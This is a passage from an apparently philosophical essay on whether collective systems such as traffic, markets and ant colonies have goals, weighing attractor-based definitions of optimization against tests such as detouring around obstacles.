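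The short road is never slower than the highway, so everyone takes it, and the trip takes everyone an hour. If half the drivers had taken the highway, they would have been no worse off, and the other half would have arrived in 30 minutes, reducing the average from 60 minutes to 45. Yet Beckmann's function is lower when everyone takes the short road (30 minutes per driver) than when drivers divide evenly between the two (37.5 minutes).

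The ratio of 60 to 45 is 4/3, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't be higher in any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof. Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes with x cars on it. Let f be the number of cars on it at equilibrium and g the number in the best possible pattern.

1. Freeze every road at its equilibrium travel time. Every driver is already on a quickest route at those times, so rearranging the drivers into the best pattern can't lower the total. The equilibrium total is therefore no more than the best pattern's total *at the frozen times*.
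2. The frozen times overstate what the best pattern really costs, because some roads would be emptier and therefore faster. On each of those roads the overstatement is a × g × (f − g).
3. For a given f, this is largest when g is half of f, which makes it af²/4. That is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium total, f × (af + b).
4. So the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best total.

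The proof uses only two facts, that each driver is on a quickest route and that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. It doesn't assume that drivers are pursuing a short total travel time, even imperfectly, so the result isn't a sign that they are. If travel times don't rise in a straight line, the guarantee disappears. Suppose Pigou's short road stays fast until nearly everyone is on it and then slows abruptly to an hour. Sending 1% of drivers by the highway would cut the average trip to under a minute, but the drivers still all take the short road and need an hour. Their motives are the same as before, but the outcome is now many times worse than the best one available.

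Efficiency also changes during the day as traffic builds up. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) reports that, in studies of Boston, London and New York, the pattern drivers settle into is as efficient as possible when traffic is light, fluctuates in efficiency as traffic increases, and becomes efficient again when traffic is very heavy. Commuters are unlikely to share a goal when traffic is light, lose it as traffic increases and regain it once the roads are full, so an efficient pattern is weak evidence of a shared goal.

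### A jam that outlasts its cars

Drivers on a single road can also produce a stable pattern that all of them would rather avoid. In 2008 a Japanese team that included the physicist Yuki Sugiyama reported an experiment in which cars drove round a flat, circular track 230 metres long, with no junctions or lane closures. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) describes how the cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed, and how a jam formed by itself roughly ten minutes later.

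The even spacing is an unstable equilibrium, like the ball on top of the upturned bowl. If one driver gets a little too close to the car in front and brakes, the driver behind has to brake slightly harder, and on a crowded track the disturbance grows as it passes from car to car until one almost stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards round the track even though the cars only move forwards.

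The group repeated the experiment on a larger scale inside a baseball stadium, the Nagoya Dome. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues describe the results in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013). Students drove identical cars round a 314-metre circle, aiming for 30 km/h, while a laser scanner tracked their positions. The researchers varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, showed both free and jammed flow with 28 to 30, and jammed with more than 30. In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, about as fast as jams move on real expressways.

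These thresholds come mostly from the second of the two days. On the first, the students drove so cautiously that adding cars didn't make their speeds more uneven, and the researchers left most of that day's data out of the main analysis. This makes the exact number of cars less certain and suggests that whether a jam forms depends on how people drive as well as how many of them there are.

A jam keeps its shape and speed while every car in it leaves and others take their place, much as a committee can outlive all its original members. People sometimes take this kind of continuity as a sign that a group is something more than its members. Yet the students had instructions to drive at 30 km/h, and the jam prevented them from doing so.

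One driver behaving differently can be enough to remove a jam. In trials on a similar ring, published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues found that more than 20 cars repeatedly formed stop-and-go waves, and that controlling the speed of a single automated car damped them. The engineers who had programmed that car were aiming for smooth traffic, but the other drivers were only reacting to the car in front, as they had in the jam.

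### Every stable equilibrium has an as-if objective

Nearly every stable system minimises something, so traffic is not unusual in minimising Beckmann's function. A *Lyapunov function*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a quantity that is zero at an equilibrium, is positive everywhere else nearby, and falls along every path the system can take there. Beckmann's function becomes one if we subtract its lowest value and assume that drivers shift gradually towards faster routes.

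Lyapunov showed in 1892 that an equilibrium with such a function is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that a system that starts close to it stays close and eventually settles there. In the mid-twentieth century, José Luis Massera, Jaroslav Kurzweil and others proved *converse* theorems showing that an asymptotically stable equilibrium must have a Lyapunov function if the system changes according to a sufficiently smooth rule.

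The basic idea of the proof is simple. Start the system at some distance x₀ from its equilibrium, let it run, and add up the square of its remaining distance over all future time:

V(x₀) = ∫₀^∞ x(t)² dt.

A moment later, a little of that future has become the past, so what remains to be added up is smaller. V therefore falls along every path until the system reaches equilibrium. For the ball in syrup, where x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), the integral comes to x₀²/(2k). (If a system approaches its equilibrium so slowly that the integral would be infinite, the proofs replace the square with a function that shrinks faster.)

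This recipe needs only the system's future path. Anyone who can predict where a stable system will go can turn that prediction into a quantity the system minimises, but using the quantity to explain why the system goes there would be circular. Versions of the theorem cover repeating cycles as well as single states. So in any smooth model of the ring road where the jam is an attractor, some quantity steadily falls as the jam forms, and the cars behave as if forming the jam were their goal.

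A stable system also has many Lyapunov functions, and they can rank the same two states differently. Suppose two separate markets, one for apples and one for bread, each have a price that moves steadily back to equilibrium. If *a* and *b* are the distances of the two prices from equilibrium, then a² + b² falls along every path, and so does a² + 10b². On one day the apple price is off by 2 and the bread price is right, and on another the apple price is right and the bread price is off by 1. The apple day is worse by the first function (4 against 1), and the bread day is worse by the second (4 against 10). Someone whose goal was to keep both prices at equilibrium could be asked which failure mattered more, but the behaviour of the two prices gives no reason to prefer either answer.

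Beckmann's function differs from these manufactured ones because an analyst can write it down from a map and a table of travel times before any car sets out, and it accounts for each driver's choice as well as the final pattern. Game theorists call such a function a *potential*, and Wolitzky points out that most games don't have one. But having a potential has little to do with having a common purpose. Even the prisoner's dilemma has a potential. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A player gains exactly 1 by switching to defection, whatever the other player does. The number of defectors is therefore a potential, and the pair behaves as if it were trying to maximise defection, even though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

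Traffic has a potential because of a symmetry in how drivers delay each other. As Braess and colleagues roughly put it, each driver holds up the others as much as they hold up that driver. The symmetry fails when cars and lorries share a road, since a lorry may slow a car far more than a car slows a lorry. Beckmann's method then no longer works in general, though Correa and Stier-Moses note that mathematicians can still prove by other means that equilibria exist. Drivers are still looking for the quickest way to work, and traffic can still settle into a pattern that none of them can improve on alone. Beckmann's function is therefore not evidence of a collective goal, since adding lorries can remove the function without changing what any driver wants.

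None of this is evidence against a system having a goal, because systems with goals also have Lyapunov functions. The square of the temperature gap is a Lyapunov function for both the heated room and the cooling cup of tea.

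## Whether an attractor is already a weak goal

Some researchers accept that things like the cup of tea have very weak goals, so the example is not a problem for them. On their view, a marble, a market and a traveller on the way to the post office all have goals and differ only in degree, which means they need no further criterion to tell which of the three has one.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint worked out a definition that shows what this position amounts to. An *optimizing system*, in Flint's sense, tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by taking a guess *x* and moving it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². If each move is 0.05 times the slope, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and so on towards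 1.414. Overwrite the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, and the next three are 1.354, 1.399 and 1.411. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such treatment. (The basin does have edges. A guess of 0 never moves, because the curve is flat there, and a guess of −1 ends up at −1.414.)

As another example, Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the crew rebuilds them and still finishes the house.

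Like the marble in the bowl, a ball in a valley shows both plasticity and persistence, so it also qualifies. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one makes them all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite doesn't either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one. Scarf's circling prices don't qualify for the same reason, but the crate market that settled at 20 dollars and the commuters who split evenly between two routes both do.

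Flint reserves the term "goal-directed" for a smaller class of agents, but treats the difference between a ball and a purposeful machine as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that can carry the ball over a barrier makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, and a small change to the robot's code could send the ball somewhere else. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail accepts simple attractors as optimizers but considers them boring and agents more interesting. The group writes that people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a simple attractor is neither.

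### Does it take energy?

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as an attractor that is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which excludes a marble at rest in a bowl. A system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when no energy or matter flows through it and nothing further will happen, like tea that has gone cold. A candle flame is far from equilibrium and lasts only while wax and oxygen keep arriving. On Heylighen's interpretation, plasticity and persistence need no separate explanation, because they are what happens inside a basin of attraction.

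*Goal-directedness*, an older Principia Cybernetica Web page that Heylighen wrote with Cliff Joslyn, distinguishes stability from goal-directedness by effort. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one has to act to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This does separate the tea, which reaches room temperature unaided, from a room heated to 20 degrees on a freezing day, which gets cold as soon as the heater stops.

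Restricting goals to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium doesn't help much with groups. Farms, lorries and shops use energy all the time, so an egg market meets that condition easily. Any price, whether two dollars or six, would disappear if everybody stopped working. To exclude the market, we would have to say that nobody works *in order to* bring the price to two dollars, and whether that is true is the question the restriction was supposed to answer.

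Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the restriction also excludes too much. They study Lenia, a simulated world consisting of a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns of cells hold their shape and glide across the grid. The researchers put four of these patterns into ten environments containing blind regions, from which no information reaches the surrounding cells, and started each pattern in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt them, although the rules include nothing about avoidance. The fourth usually died, meaning its cells' values fell to almost zero.

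A pattern's shape is an attractor, but its heading can vary because the rules don't favour any direction. A small blind patch on the right flank distorts the pattern, which then regains its shape but points further left. Big turns happened only when the pattern was badly distorted and recovered slowly, and the patches that caused these turns were close to places where a patch would have destroyed the pattern.

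Lenia has no energy variable, so by Heylighen's restriction its patterns can't have goals, whatever they do. Cool and colleagues suggest that the shape of a system's basin might measure goal-directedness instead, with marbles and Lenia patterns on the same scale, but they leave open whether it can. They are right that it would be odd for a goal to depend on whether a programmer included energy in a simulation. Still, the case against Heylighen relies on the impression that turning away from danger is purposeful, much as his own case relies on the impression that a marble's return isn't. By Cool and colleagues' own account, the patterns avoid danger as a by-product of recovering their shape, and could just as well have turned towards the blind region.

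Other writers tie goals to self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's perception and movement, but only as part of how the organism keeps itself going. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise takes the most basic goal of an autonomous system to be staying viable, and adds that a system can return to an attractor without itself being able to anticipate what is coming. On either view, to say that the egg market has a goal, one would have to show that the price's return helps keep the market in existence, not just that the price is stable. This could be true, since farms close if eggs stay too cheap for too long.

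### Goals in balls and hurricanes

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock count a marble in a bowl and a hurricane as goal-directed to some degree. They attribute persistence and plasticity to a *field*, a large structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it wherever it is. A torpedo homes in on a ship through the ship's sound field, and a dung beetle uses the light of the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from its rivals. Because the field extends over the whole route, it can correct the torpedo's or beetle's course at any point. The marble moves within a gravitational field and the hurricane within a mass of warm, rising air.

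The best argument for this view is that perhaps we deny the marble a goal only because Newton explained its motion so well. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, imagines that biologists discover a law predicting the movements of food-seeking bacteria almost perfectly. The bacteria would start to look like falling rocks, but their behaviour would be the same as before, so it would be strange to conclude that they had never been seeking food. Nagel himself conceded that people before Newton might reasonably have counted a pendulum as goal-directed.

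The argument shows that explaining a behaviour doesn't remove a goal that was already there, but not that the marble had a goal to begin with. People before Newton may have been wrong to attribute goals to pendulums.

Field theory also needs a way to compare how goal-directed systems are, and it has two. Babcock uses the degree of persistence and plasticity in a system. The later paper counts how many levels of structure are nested inside the system and how many such hierarchies run side by side. The two measures can disagree, and counting structure is open to the same objection as Nagel's repairs. Bedau adds to his pendulum until traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the rubber band, but the added structure brings the system no closer to wanting anything.

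McShea and Babcock mention markets among the fields that guide people's behaviour, which would mean the shopper has the goal, not the market. But in their account of embryos, cells secrete substances that form a chemical gradient, which then guides what the cells become. Buyers and sellers similarly produce a price that guides what they do next. If this kind of feedback makes the growing embryo goal-directed as a whole, it's hard to see how McShea and Babcock could deny that the market is at least slightly goal-directed too.

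### A bottle cap, a liver and a Go master

Under a different definition, a system is optimizing for a result if there is more of that result than there would be if the system were missing or had its parts scrambled. The AI researcher Daniel Filan has two well-known counterexamples. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one, but the cap isn't trying to keep it there. And Filan couldn't earn money without a working liver, so by this definition his liver is optimizing his bank balance. The definition gives the same kind of false positive for groups. If every egg farm in the country disappeared, the price of eggs would soar, but it would be silly to conclude that egg farmers are working together to keep eggs cheap.

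Under Flint's definition, a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system. The states in which the water stays in the bottle make up both the target and the basin, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states into a smaller one, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint counts a person earning a living within an economy as an optimizing system, but rejects the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star is the part doing the orbiting.

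That is a reasonable thing to say about livers, but with groups we want to know whose aim it is. The builders in the sealed chamber might share the aim of finishing the house, or each might care only about wages and do whatever the foreman says. The people, bricks and blueprint converge on a house in both cases, so Flint's definition applies equally to both crews. It leaves open whether the aim belongs to the crew, the foreman or whoever drew the blueprint.

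The missing-or-scrambled definition also has the opposite fault of overlooking real optimizers. Filan shows this in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In the original, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise. In Filan's version, someone playing Go chooses moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing really badly. Removing the player would improve their side's chances, so by the definition they aren't optimizing for a win.

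One respondent to Filan argues that a player who cared only about their side winning would have let Shin play, so the real goal must be something like winning unaided. But the player doesn't know Shin is there, and the respondent admits that the argument has difficulty with agents who are mistaken about their situation. A group can be in the same position. Suppose villagers are searching for a lost child, and a professional rescue team they don't know about will step in if they give up. The child might be found sooner without the villagers, but if any group has a collective goal, they do. Filan thinks Flint's definition gets the Go player right, at least against a weaker opponent.

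### Counting the states

Flint's definition also has a weakness, because "small" and "larger" depend on how we count. If a metal bar is hot at one end, its temperature evens out, and it does so again if someone warms another spot. For a given amount of heat, the temperature can vary along the bar in endlessly many ways but can be uniform in only one, so the bar seems to meet the definition. But if we count arrangements of atoms instead of temperatures, nearly all of them look uniform, and the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint uses this second way of counting to rule out the universe as a whole, which is also moving towards a state that includes nearly all possible arrangements.

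But the same count rules out the ball. As it rolls to a stop, its motion turns into heat in the ground, and the slightly warmer ground can be arranged in vastly more ways than the cooler ground could. As *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains, the laws of physics allow disorder to decrease in one part of a system, but never in the whole. The ball ends up in a small set of states only if we track its position and ignore the heat, but Flint asks for an analysis of the complete physical system.

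The basin's size relative to the target is also easy to inflate. If we fix ten spring-loaded switches to the side of the valley, each of which snaps off when released, every position of the ball can occur with 1,024 settings of the switches, only one of which lasts. The basin becomes 1,024 times as large and the target stays the same size, but the ball rolls exactly as it did before. Flint excludes the billiard table, but it qualifies if we record only whether any ball is moving, because the balls always come to rest.

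Whether a group seems to have hit a narrow target can depend on how we describe its possible states. If we record only how many of the 4,000 commuters take each of the two routes, there are 4,001 possible splits, and only one is even. If we record which driver takes which route, about one assignment in 79 is exactly even. A target that includes everything within 100 cars of even covers about 5% of the splits but more than 99% of the assignments. So the commuters' even split is a narrow target if we count splits, but roughly what 4,000 coin tosses would produce if we count assignments. Similarly, an egg market returns to a stable state if we track the average price, but probably doesn't if we track which farm supplies which shop.

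A defender can fairly answer that some descriptions are more natural than others, and that nobody would seriously include the switches. But the description then reflects what the observer finds interesting.

### Found or projected?

Okasha suspects that goals in general may work like this. Perhaps the things biologists call goal-directed have in common only that they all strike us as similar to someone consciously aiming at something. He gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is a real category in nature. Biologists seldom use the term, although they use "function" constantly. The examples are so varied that knowing how a salmon finds its home stream doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a limb. And psychologists have found that people tend to see purposes where there are none, starting in childhood.

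*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness in AI agents objectively. It identifies problems with determining a system's goals from either its behavior or its internal activity.

Okasha's third ground is weaker than it looks, because seeing something where it is absent doesn't show that it never exists. People see faces in clouds, for example, but they also see real faces. His second ground is better, especially against defining goals by attractors, since that definition covers the most varied set of systems. Okasha allows that goals could still be real if the systems that have them share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the end state.

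### What the label would predict

Some of this dispute is about the word "goal". Suppose one economist says that the egg market has a weak goal of two-dollar eggs, and another says that it merely has an equilibrium there. If they expect the same prices after the next outbreak of flu, and after any other change, they disagree only about what to call the pattern. If every attractor has a goal, "weak" has to make the distinction that "goal" used to make. Those who use "goal" or "optimizer" broadly therefore still need a second distinction. Dovetail separates attractors from agents, and McShea and Babcock separate the ball from the beetle.

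The disagreement is more than verbal when the label changes what people expect a system to do. Knowing only that a system has an attractor, we can expect it to return after disturbances that leave it within its basin. Knowing its goal lets us make other predictions, some of which conflict with the record of where the system settles. Bedau points out that if attractors were goals, we would assign the wrong goal to a faulty system. For example, a crew sailing for a port with a compass that is ten degrees out might reach the same stretch of empty coast on every voyage. The coast would be the attractor even though the port is the goal. Someone who knows the goal can predict that the crew will reach the port once the compass is repaired, but someone who has only a list of past landings cannot. A system can even have a goal with no corresponding attractor, as in Okasha's example of a salmon heading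 for a stream that has dried up.

Similarly, if chicken feed became permanently more expensive, an egg price that was only an equilibrium would rise and stay higher, but if the industry were aiming at two dollars, we should expect it to look for another way to return to that price.

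## Reaching the same end by new means when blocked

The psychologist William James thought that finding another way to the same end when the usual one is blocked was the mark of a mind. A marble never does this. His textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), first published in 1890, compares iron filings with Romeo. The filings move straight towards a magnet, much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for as long as it stays there, even though the way round its edge is short. But if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another route.

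James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although dipping down to its rim would free them. A frog in the same position explores until it has swum down and out. The filings and the bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the end only by luck, whereas with Romeo, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed".

James's test distinguishes the marble from the traveller to the post office, which plasticity and persistence could not do. If a ruler is stood on edge between the marble and the bottom of the bowl, the marble comes to rest against the ruler. A barrier also stops Flint's ball in the valley, so the ball alone fails the test, but it passes when combined with his robot, which can lift it over the barrier.

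### What the test requires

A system passes the test only if the obstacle is new to it, its means change, and its end stays the same. Without the last condition, everything would pass, because every blocked thing ends up somewhere.

James doesn't require the obstacle to be new, but an experiment he describes on headless frogs shows why novelty matters. If a physiologist puts acid on the frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that no mere machine would do this, since pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel just because the first is empty.

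James reports the argument without endorsing it, and later remarks that a headless frog's movements are almost as regular as a jumping jack's. The spinal cord may contain a second reflex that takes over if the irritation continues. Similarly, a hospital's emergency generator keeps the lights on when the mains supply fails, but only because an engineer planned for that failure. Requiring a new obstacle can exclude such backups.

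Even a river passes the test of reaching the same end by new means when blocked. If a landslide blocks its valley, the water collects behind the debris, spills over at the lowest point and reaches the sea by a route it has never taken before.

### One step back, two steps forward

The social theorist Jon Elster has a related test that rivers fail. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he describes natural selection as a machine that receives random mutations, keeps those that immediately improve reproduction and discards the rest. It stops once every available mutation would make things worse, even if a much better design is only a few mutations away.

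The first is *waiting*, which means turning down an improvement to get a bigger one later. Suppose form A of a protein is worth 5 to an organism, form B is worth 6 and form C is worth 9. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but B can't turn into C. If B turns up first, selection keeps it and the protein can no longer become C.

The other is an *indirect strategy*, which means accepting a loss now to make a larger gain later. Now suppose B is worth only 3, and A can turn into C only through B. Selection discards B every time, so the organism is stuck with A. A person who knew about C would put up with B for a while, just as an investor gives up spending money now to have more later.

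Elster traces the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who compared appetite to a falling stone. The stone takes the straightest path towards the centre of the earth and breaks on the rocks, though it could have got closer by turning aside. Unlike the stone, a river can flow sideways, but its water never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley beyond. Flint's robot has to raise the ball before the ball can roll any lower.

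However, a single successful detour proves little. Elster accepts that natural selection sometimes reaches the higher peak by chance, for example when the environment changes and a feature that evolved for one use turns out to suit another. He claims that selection, unlike people, has no general ability to do this.

For groups, it is hard to work out who takes the loss and who gets the gain. An egg farmer who feeds young hens for months before they lay is using an indirect strategy, and the egg market is full of such farmers. But in the model of the crate market, the price responds only to the current shortage or glut. If all the egg producers instead sold at a loss for a year to drive out a newcomer, and then raised their prices together, that would be good evidence that they were acting as a group, because no single producer would gain by doing it alone.

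Elster uses the same reasoning against theories that explain a government policy by its long-run benefits to a class of people. If the policy harms them at first, and nobody intends the later benefit, the early harm should have ended the policy. Anyone who explains the policy by the later benefit therefore needs evidence that somebody planned it.

### A price cap and its queues

Markets can seem to pass James's test. When a government caps a price, people queue for hours, do favours for shopkeepers or pay extra under the counter, as if the market had the goal of a higher price and had found another way to reach it.

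Take the crate market again, where buyers want 100 − 2p crates, sellers offer 3p, and the price settled at 20 dollars with 60 crates sold. Now suppose that the government caps the price at 15. Sellers offer only 45 crates, while buyers want 70. If the crates go to whoever is first in line, the queue grows until enough buyers give up. Buyers want exactly 45 crates when each one costs them 27.50, so the wait can grow until it is as unwelcome as paying another 12.50. (This assumes that everyone minds waiting equally.)

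The old outcome doesn't come back. The full cost to buyers is now above 20, sellers receive less than before, and 15 fewer crates change hands. Buyers lose time worth 562.50 dollars in total by waiting, and none of that value goes to the sellers, because the lost time can't be transferred to them.

Secret payments make a better case that the market has a goal, because they restore the old outcome by new means despite the price cap. If every buyer secretly pays the seller an extra five dollars per crate and nobody is caught, sellers again receive 20 dollars per crate and offer 60 crates, exactly the number buyers want at that price.

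But this works only because secret payments carry no extra cost and so cancel the cap completely. If fines cost sellers an average of 2.50 per crate sold this way, sellers offer 3 × (p − 2.50) crates when buyers pay *p* in total, and the total price settles at 21.50.

| | Buyer's full cost | Seller keeps | Crates sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $20.00 | $20.00 | 60 |
| Cap of $15, with a queue | $27.50 | $15.00 | 45 |
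| Cap of $15, secret payments, no fines | $20.00 | $20.00 | 60 |
| Cap of $15, secret payments, fines | $21.50 | $19.00 | 57 |

Nothing in the last row pushes the market back towards 60 crates. If the traders as a group had been aiming at 60, we should expect them to try to recover the missing three, just as Romeo would look for a gate if he found broken glass on top of the wall. Some traders may well find ways to avoid the fines, but they would do it to save 2.50 a crate. In every row, buyers want crates that are worth more to them than the price, and sellers want sales that bring in more than they cost. Those aims stay fixed while the collective outcome changes with the obstacle, so the individual traders are the ones adapting.

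### Ants and people in the same maze

Some groups do get round an obstacle and reach the same end. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes. Both had to move a T-shaped load through a rectangular space with three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after indirect manoeuvres, and the obvious first move, putting its long end into the first slit, is wrong.

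The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 mm long. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), they worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The load smelled of food, so they mistook it for something worth taking home to their nest, which lay beyond the second slit. The people were volunteers who worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26, and held the load by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Some groups could talk. Others had to keep silent and avoid gestures, and sometimes wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so, much like the ants, they had little except the pull of the load to communicate with.

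Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, gives the success rates:

| Who moved the load | How often they solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very rarely, however long they tried |
| About 7 ants | About half the time, eventually |
| About 80 ants | Every time, given enough attempts |
| Single people | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |
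| Silent groups of people | About 17% in under 13 attempts |

Dreyer and colleagues found that people outperformed ants at problem solving on average, though the best ant groups did better than the worst groups of people. The subheading of Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025), "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving", is true only of those extremes. Ants also improved in larger groups, while people who couldn't talk got worse.

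The ants don't seem to need to understand the maze to improve. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whichever direction the load is already moving. Simulated ants following these rules performed much like real ones. With 80 ants on the load, no single ant can change its direction much, so after hitting a wall the load tends to slide along it until it reaches an opening. Occasionally the load leaves the wall and hits it somewhere else, which helps the group avoid going round in circles. A small group's load wanders more randomly and gets trapped in dead ends.

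The Weizmann Institute's article describes the ant groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner", though this model requires neither calculation nor strategy. The load's momentum works as a short-term memory of its direction, but neither the momentum nor any ant in the model compares routes.

An earlier experiment with the same species also shows how fixed rules can produce a change of means. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that ants carrying a large piece of food switch from moving towards the nest to swinging from side to side when they meet an obstacle, which helps them get round it. The swinging arises from a conflict between ants that pull towards the nest and ants that pull in the direction the load is moving. The researchers couldn't explain it with a model in which every ant knows where the nest is and the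 load follows their average effort.

So from the outside, a large group of ants behaves like Romeo, though the rules it follows are nearly as simple as a river's. It also does better than the market under a price cap, because the load still reaches the nest side of the maze.

### Whose flexibility is it?

A group might get round an obstacle only because one clever member shows it the way. The maze experiment controls for this by giving the same puzzle to single ants. They nearly always failed, and weakness doesn't explain why, because their T-shaped load was smaller to match their size. The success of 80 ants must depend on how their efforts combine.

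Among people, by contrast, groups who could talk performed about as well as their average member and no better than their best one, according to the laboratory's own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. On Giancotti's figures, they did slightly better than people working alone. The researchers suspect that these groups informally settled on a leader but weren't good at choosing one. If so, most of the flexibility came from the leader.

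Even among ants, the group sometimes shares the credit with individuals. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, the physicist Ofer Feinerman, who led the maze research, explains that collective motion helps ants roll a load over rocks but would leave it stuck in dead ends, where individual ants that know their way around help to free it.

Comparing the group with single ants shows where an ability comes from, but not necessarily whose goal it serves. Every ant that has just joined the load pulls towards the nest, which is also the group's goal. Those individual pulls might explain the outcome even if one ant could not have solved the maze.

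### New to whom?

The ants had never encountered this maze before, but it may still not be new in the sense the test requires. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* describes getting food through tight passages as a natural challenge for longhorn crazy ants, whether they carry it alone or together. They may therefore have evolved to handle narrow slits, much as the engineer designed the hospital to handle a power cut.

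Changing the maze every time helps only a little in telling a collective goal from a stable equilibrium. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, the researchers scattered small cubes at random between the ants and their nest and used each arrangement only once, so memorising a route would have been useless. But if a new arrangement is enough to make an obstacle new, every landslide that blocks a river is a new obstacle too. If the *kind* of obstacle has to be new, people will rarely pass the test either, since most have already dealt with similar obstacles, such as when carrying furniture through a doorway.

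It is probably better to ask how far the ability extends than whether an obstacle is new. One way to find out is to change the circumstances until the usual response no longer serves the end. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) did this with the same species in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*. While some of these ants carry a large load, others clear small stones out of its way, often before it arrives. The stones hardly hinder an ant walking alone, but they can stop the load.

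The researchers replaced the stones with beads. A load took a median of 182 seconds to get through a narrow corridor filled with beads, compared with 13 seconds when the corridor was empty, because the ants had to remove most of the beads first. In separate tests, ants cleared 259 beads in four trials with a large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs that single ants could carry. So far, the group seems to remove obstacles when, and only when, they are in its way.

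But many of the ants that cleared beads had never touched the load. A fresh scent mark, which ants leave to recruit others to food, set them off. Of the ants that removed a bead, 97% had come across a mark laid nearby within the previous two seconds. Fonio and colleagues then offered the colony tuna oil, which made the ants lay many marks but gave them nothing to carry, and some still cleared beads.

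Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal belongs to the group, because individual ants don't need to know what the clearing is for. The tuna oil result weakens that conclusion, because it shows that the clearing depends on a signal that usually accompanies a blocked load, and can start when no load exists. A person might also clear a driveway for a delivery that the shop has cancelled, but would normally stop on hearing the news. A fairer test would be whether the ants stop clearing once they have had time to find that there is nothing to carry.

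### Wanting to get through and failing

Failing the test is weaker evidence against a collective goal than passing it is for one. The silent groups of people had agreed to move the T through the maze and were all holding it, so they had a collective goal if a ship's crew has one. Yet they usually failed to get it through within 12 attempts, and did much worse than people working alone.

The force meters in the handles show that a few people began to pull, the load moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else quickly joined in. The researchers think that people who couldn't discuss the next move gave up their own ideas for the one they expected others to choose, which was usually the most obvious. Obvious moves work badly in this maze, so the quick agreement was part of what went wrong. Groups that could talk often spent tens of seconds discussing a move before anyone pulled.

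A weaker test would look for new attempts after a failure, whether or not they succeed. Pflüger and Lewes had something like this in mind when they argued that a frog with a purpose would keep trying until something worked. The filings still fail this test because they keep pressing against the card in the same way. But a marble in a shaken box would pass, because it keeps changing direction until it falls out through a hole, and nobody would say it was trying to get out.

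Unlike the marble, the silent groups chose moves that seemed to lead towards the exit, so their wrong moves were mistakes in a way that the marble's collisions with the sides of the box were not. To recognise a wrong move as a mistake, an observer has to know where the people thought the exit was and how they expected the move to bring them closer to it.

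## Holding a representation of the outcome

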